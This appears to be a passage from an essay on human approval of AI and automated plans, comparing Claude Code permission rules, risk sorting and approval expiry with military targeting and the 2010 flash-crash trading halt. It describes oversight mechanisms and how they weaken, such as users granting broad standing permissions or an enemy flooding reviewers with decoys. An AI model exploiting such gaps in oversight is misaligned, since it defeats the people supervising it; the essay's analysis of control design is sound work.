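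Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Plans may be worse than single actions, or easier to have a preference about. But users also see a plan when rejecting it wastes little work and they can tell what the whole task is for. This is some reason to ask people for a few large choices early on instead of hundreds of small ones later.

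Experienced users seem to move in that direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work longer without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Interrupting is useful for controlling work that takes 40 minutes and happens in front of the user, but much less useful for controlling a missile.

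### Holding, expiry dates and sorting

A headquarters can make **hold** the default, so that a plan lapses if nobody approves it in time. White recommends a similar default for machines that are uncertain. But good plans lapse too. In the example without a filter, 99 of every 100 unexamined plans are good, so holding them all makes sense only if a bad plan does more than 99 times as much harm as a good plan does good. With the filter, that threshold rises to about 450 times, because a smaller share of the unexamined plans is bad.

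Holding is therefore the right default for a strike on a building that might be a school, but not for moving fuel. It can be disastrous for missile defence, where doing nothing may kill the crew. An enemy who knows about the default can also exploit it by setting up decoys that trigger more plans than the staff can review.

Approvals can be set to expire. In Codex, approval of a type of action ends with the session, but many permissions last until somebody removes them. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. For about 48 per cent of users, the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

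When an approval expires, someone has to check the entry again, which takes staff time. Suppose a target list has 3,000 entries and a proper check takes an hour. If each entry expires after a year, the staff has about eight hours of checking a day. If each expires after a month, it has 100 hours a day, and overworked analysts will start renewing entries without looking. A sensible period depends on how fast the facts can change and how much harm could result from relying on an old one. An approval could also lapse in response to an event, such as a new satellite picture showing a fence that wasn't there before.

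**Sorting plans by consequence** leaves the officer more time for those that could do the most damage. Anthropic's automatic check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. An army could let a program reschedule deliveries without approval, require an officer to read any plan to move troops near a border, and require two officers with separate sources to approve any strike near homes.

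The weakness of sorting plans by risk is that somebody has to judge the consequences before anyone has examined the plan. If the database lists a school as an isolated barracks, a strike on it counts as low-risk. Sorting needs to account for how certain the facts are as well as how serious the stated consequences would be, so that a person reviews any entry nobody has checked for seven years, whatever its label.

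War on the Rocks suggests using AI to raise legal, ethical and strategic objections to each target. Such a system could have prompted a check on when anyone had last looked at the building. It would also produce more text for the commander to read, and the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

An organisation can also arrange for activity to stop automatically when something looks wrong. The best-known example comes from the **flash crash**, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

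Prices had been falling that afternoon amid worries about Greece. One investment fund was using a program to sell a very large number of E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 big American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it sold about 35,000 of them between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. At 2.45 and 28 seconds the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, with nearly half of the drop taking five thousandths of a second, according to a letter from the exchange that the SEC published.

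The fall triggered a safeguard called Stop Logic at the CME Group exchange. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). According to the regulators, quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, and prices steadied once trading resumed.

No one can investigate a crash in five seconds. FIA writes that the safeguard was meant to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The pause probably helped by breaking this chain and letting buyers' orders accumulate, which did not require anyone to understand the crash.

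There is decent evidence that the halt mattered. CFTC and SEC (2010) wrote in slides for a joint meeting that the rebound began with the halt. CME Group (2010), which was defending its own product, credited the pause with letting buyers return. It also testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at that moment while share markets, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. The fund's program kept selling until 2.51, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

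But it was a single event, and a safeguard that triggers after an extreme fall will often come just before a recovery that would have happened anyway. The market also stayed fragile. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before the crash.

The halt covered everyone trading the E-Mini. A pause on only one of many exchanges may do harm. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators' early hypothesis was that the New York Stock Exchange worsened the disruption in shares that same afternoon by slowing its own trading when no other exchange did. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June the SEC approved rules under which all American exchanges halt a share together for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

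No authority can halt two opposing armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, but an army can still interrupt chain reactions among its own systems. It might suspend automatic approvals for ten minutes if the number of proposed strikes suddenly rises tenfold, or if most of them rely on one sensor. The commander would have to exempt self-defence, and the enemy would have a reason to learn what triggers the pause.

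### Whether pausing loses to a faster rival

The Cipher Brief argues against pausing for human review. If one side lets machines act without approval and the other waits for a person to approve each action, the first may act many times before the second acts once. The article argues that human review can then be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. It limits this claim to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the result, and recommends that people keep making decisions in planning, intelligence and logistics.

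How much harm a delay does depends on how fast the enemy changes the situation, as it did in the choice between a 10-minute and a 40-minute decision. When the officer spends three minutes on each of the 20 plans picked by the filter, about 18 of them are good, and the delay makes some of those useless. If the enemy changes the situation once an hour on average, the delay loses the equivalent of about 0.9 good plans an hour, while the review catches 1.28 bad ones. Review is then worthwhile even if a bad plan does slightly less harm than a good plan does good. If the situation changes every five minutes, the delay loses about 8.3 good plans an hour, and review is worthwhile only if a bad plan is at least six and a half times as harmful as a good one is useful.

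The other 180 plans are not delayed, so even the cautious side acts at machine speed nine times out of ten. This calculation assumes the 20 plans arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive in bunches, they will queue, and the officer will need spare time or a colleague.

A broader reply, in War on the Rocks, accepts that Western armies must match their rivals' technology but argues that a government gives up an advantage if it drops its safeguards, because restraint keeps alliances together and maintains public support for a war. This is plausible for a war that a government chooses to start and needs allies to sustain. However, the article does not measure the effect, and support from allies and the public does not help a ship's crew with a missile five seconds away.

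For that crew, the objection is right about reviewing single plans. As with any automatic gun, people make the real decision earlier, when they set its limits. Requiring an operator to press a button within two seconds would add a short delay and hardly any judgement. It would also make it harder to establish afterwards who had decided, because the record would show the operator's approval and not the choice of limits.
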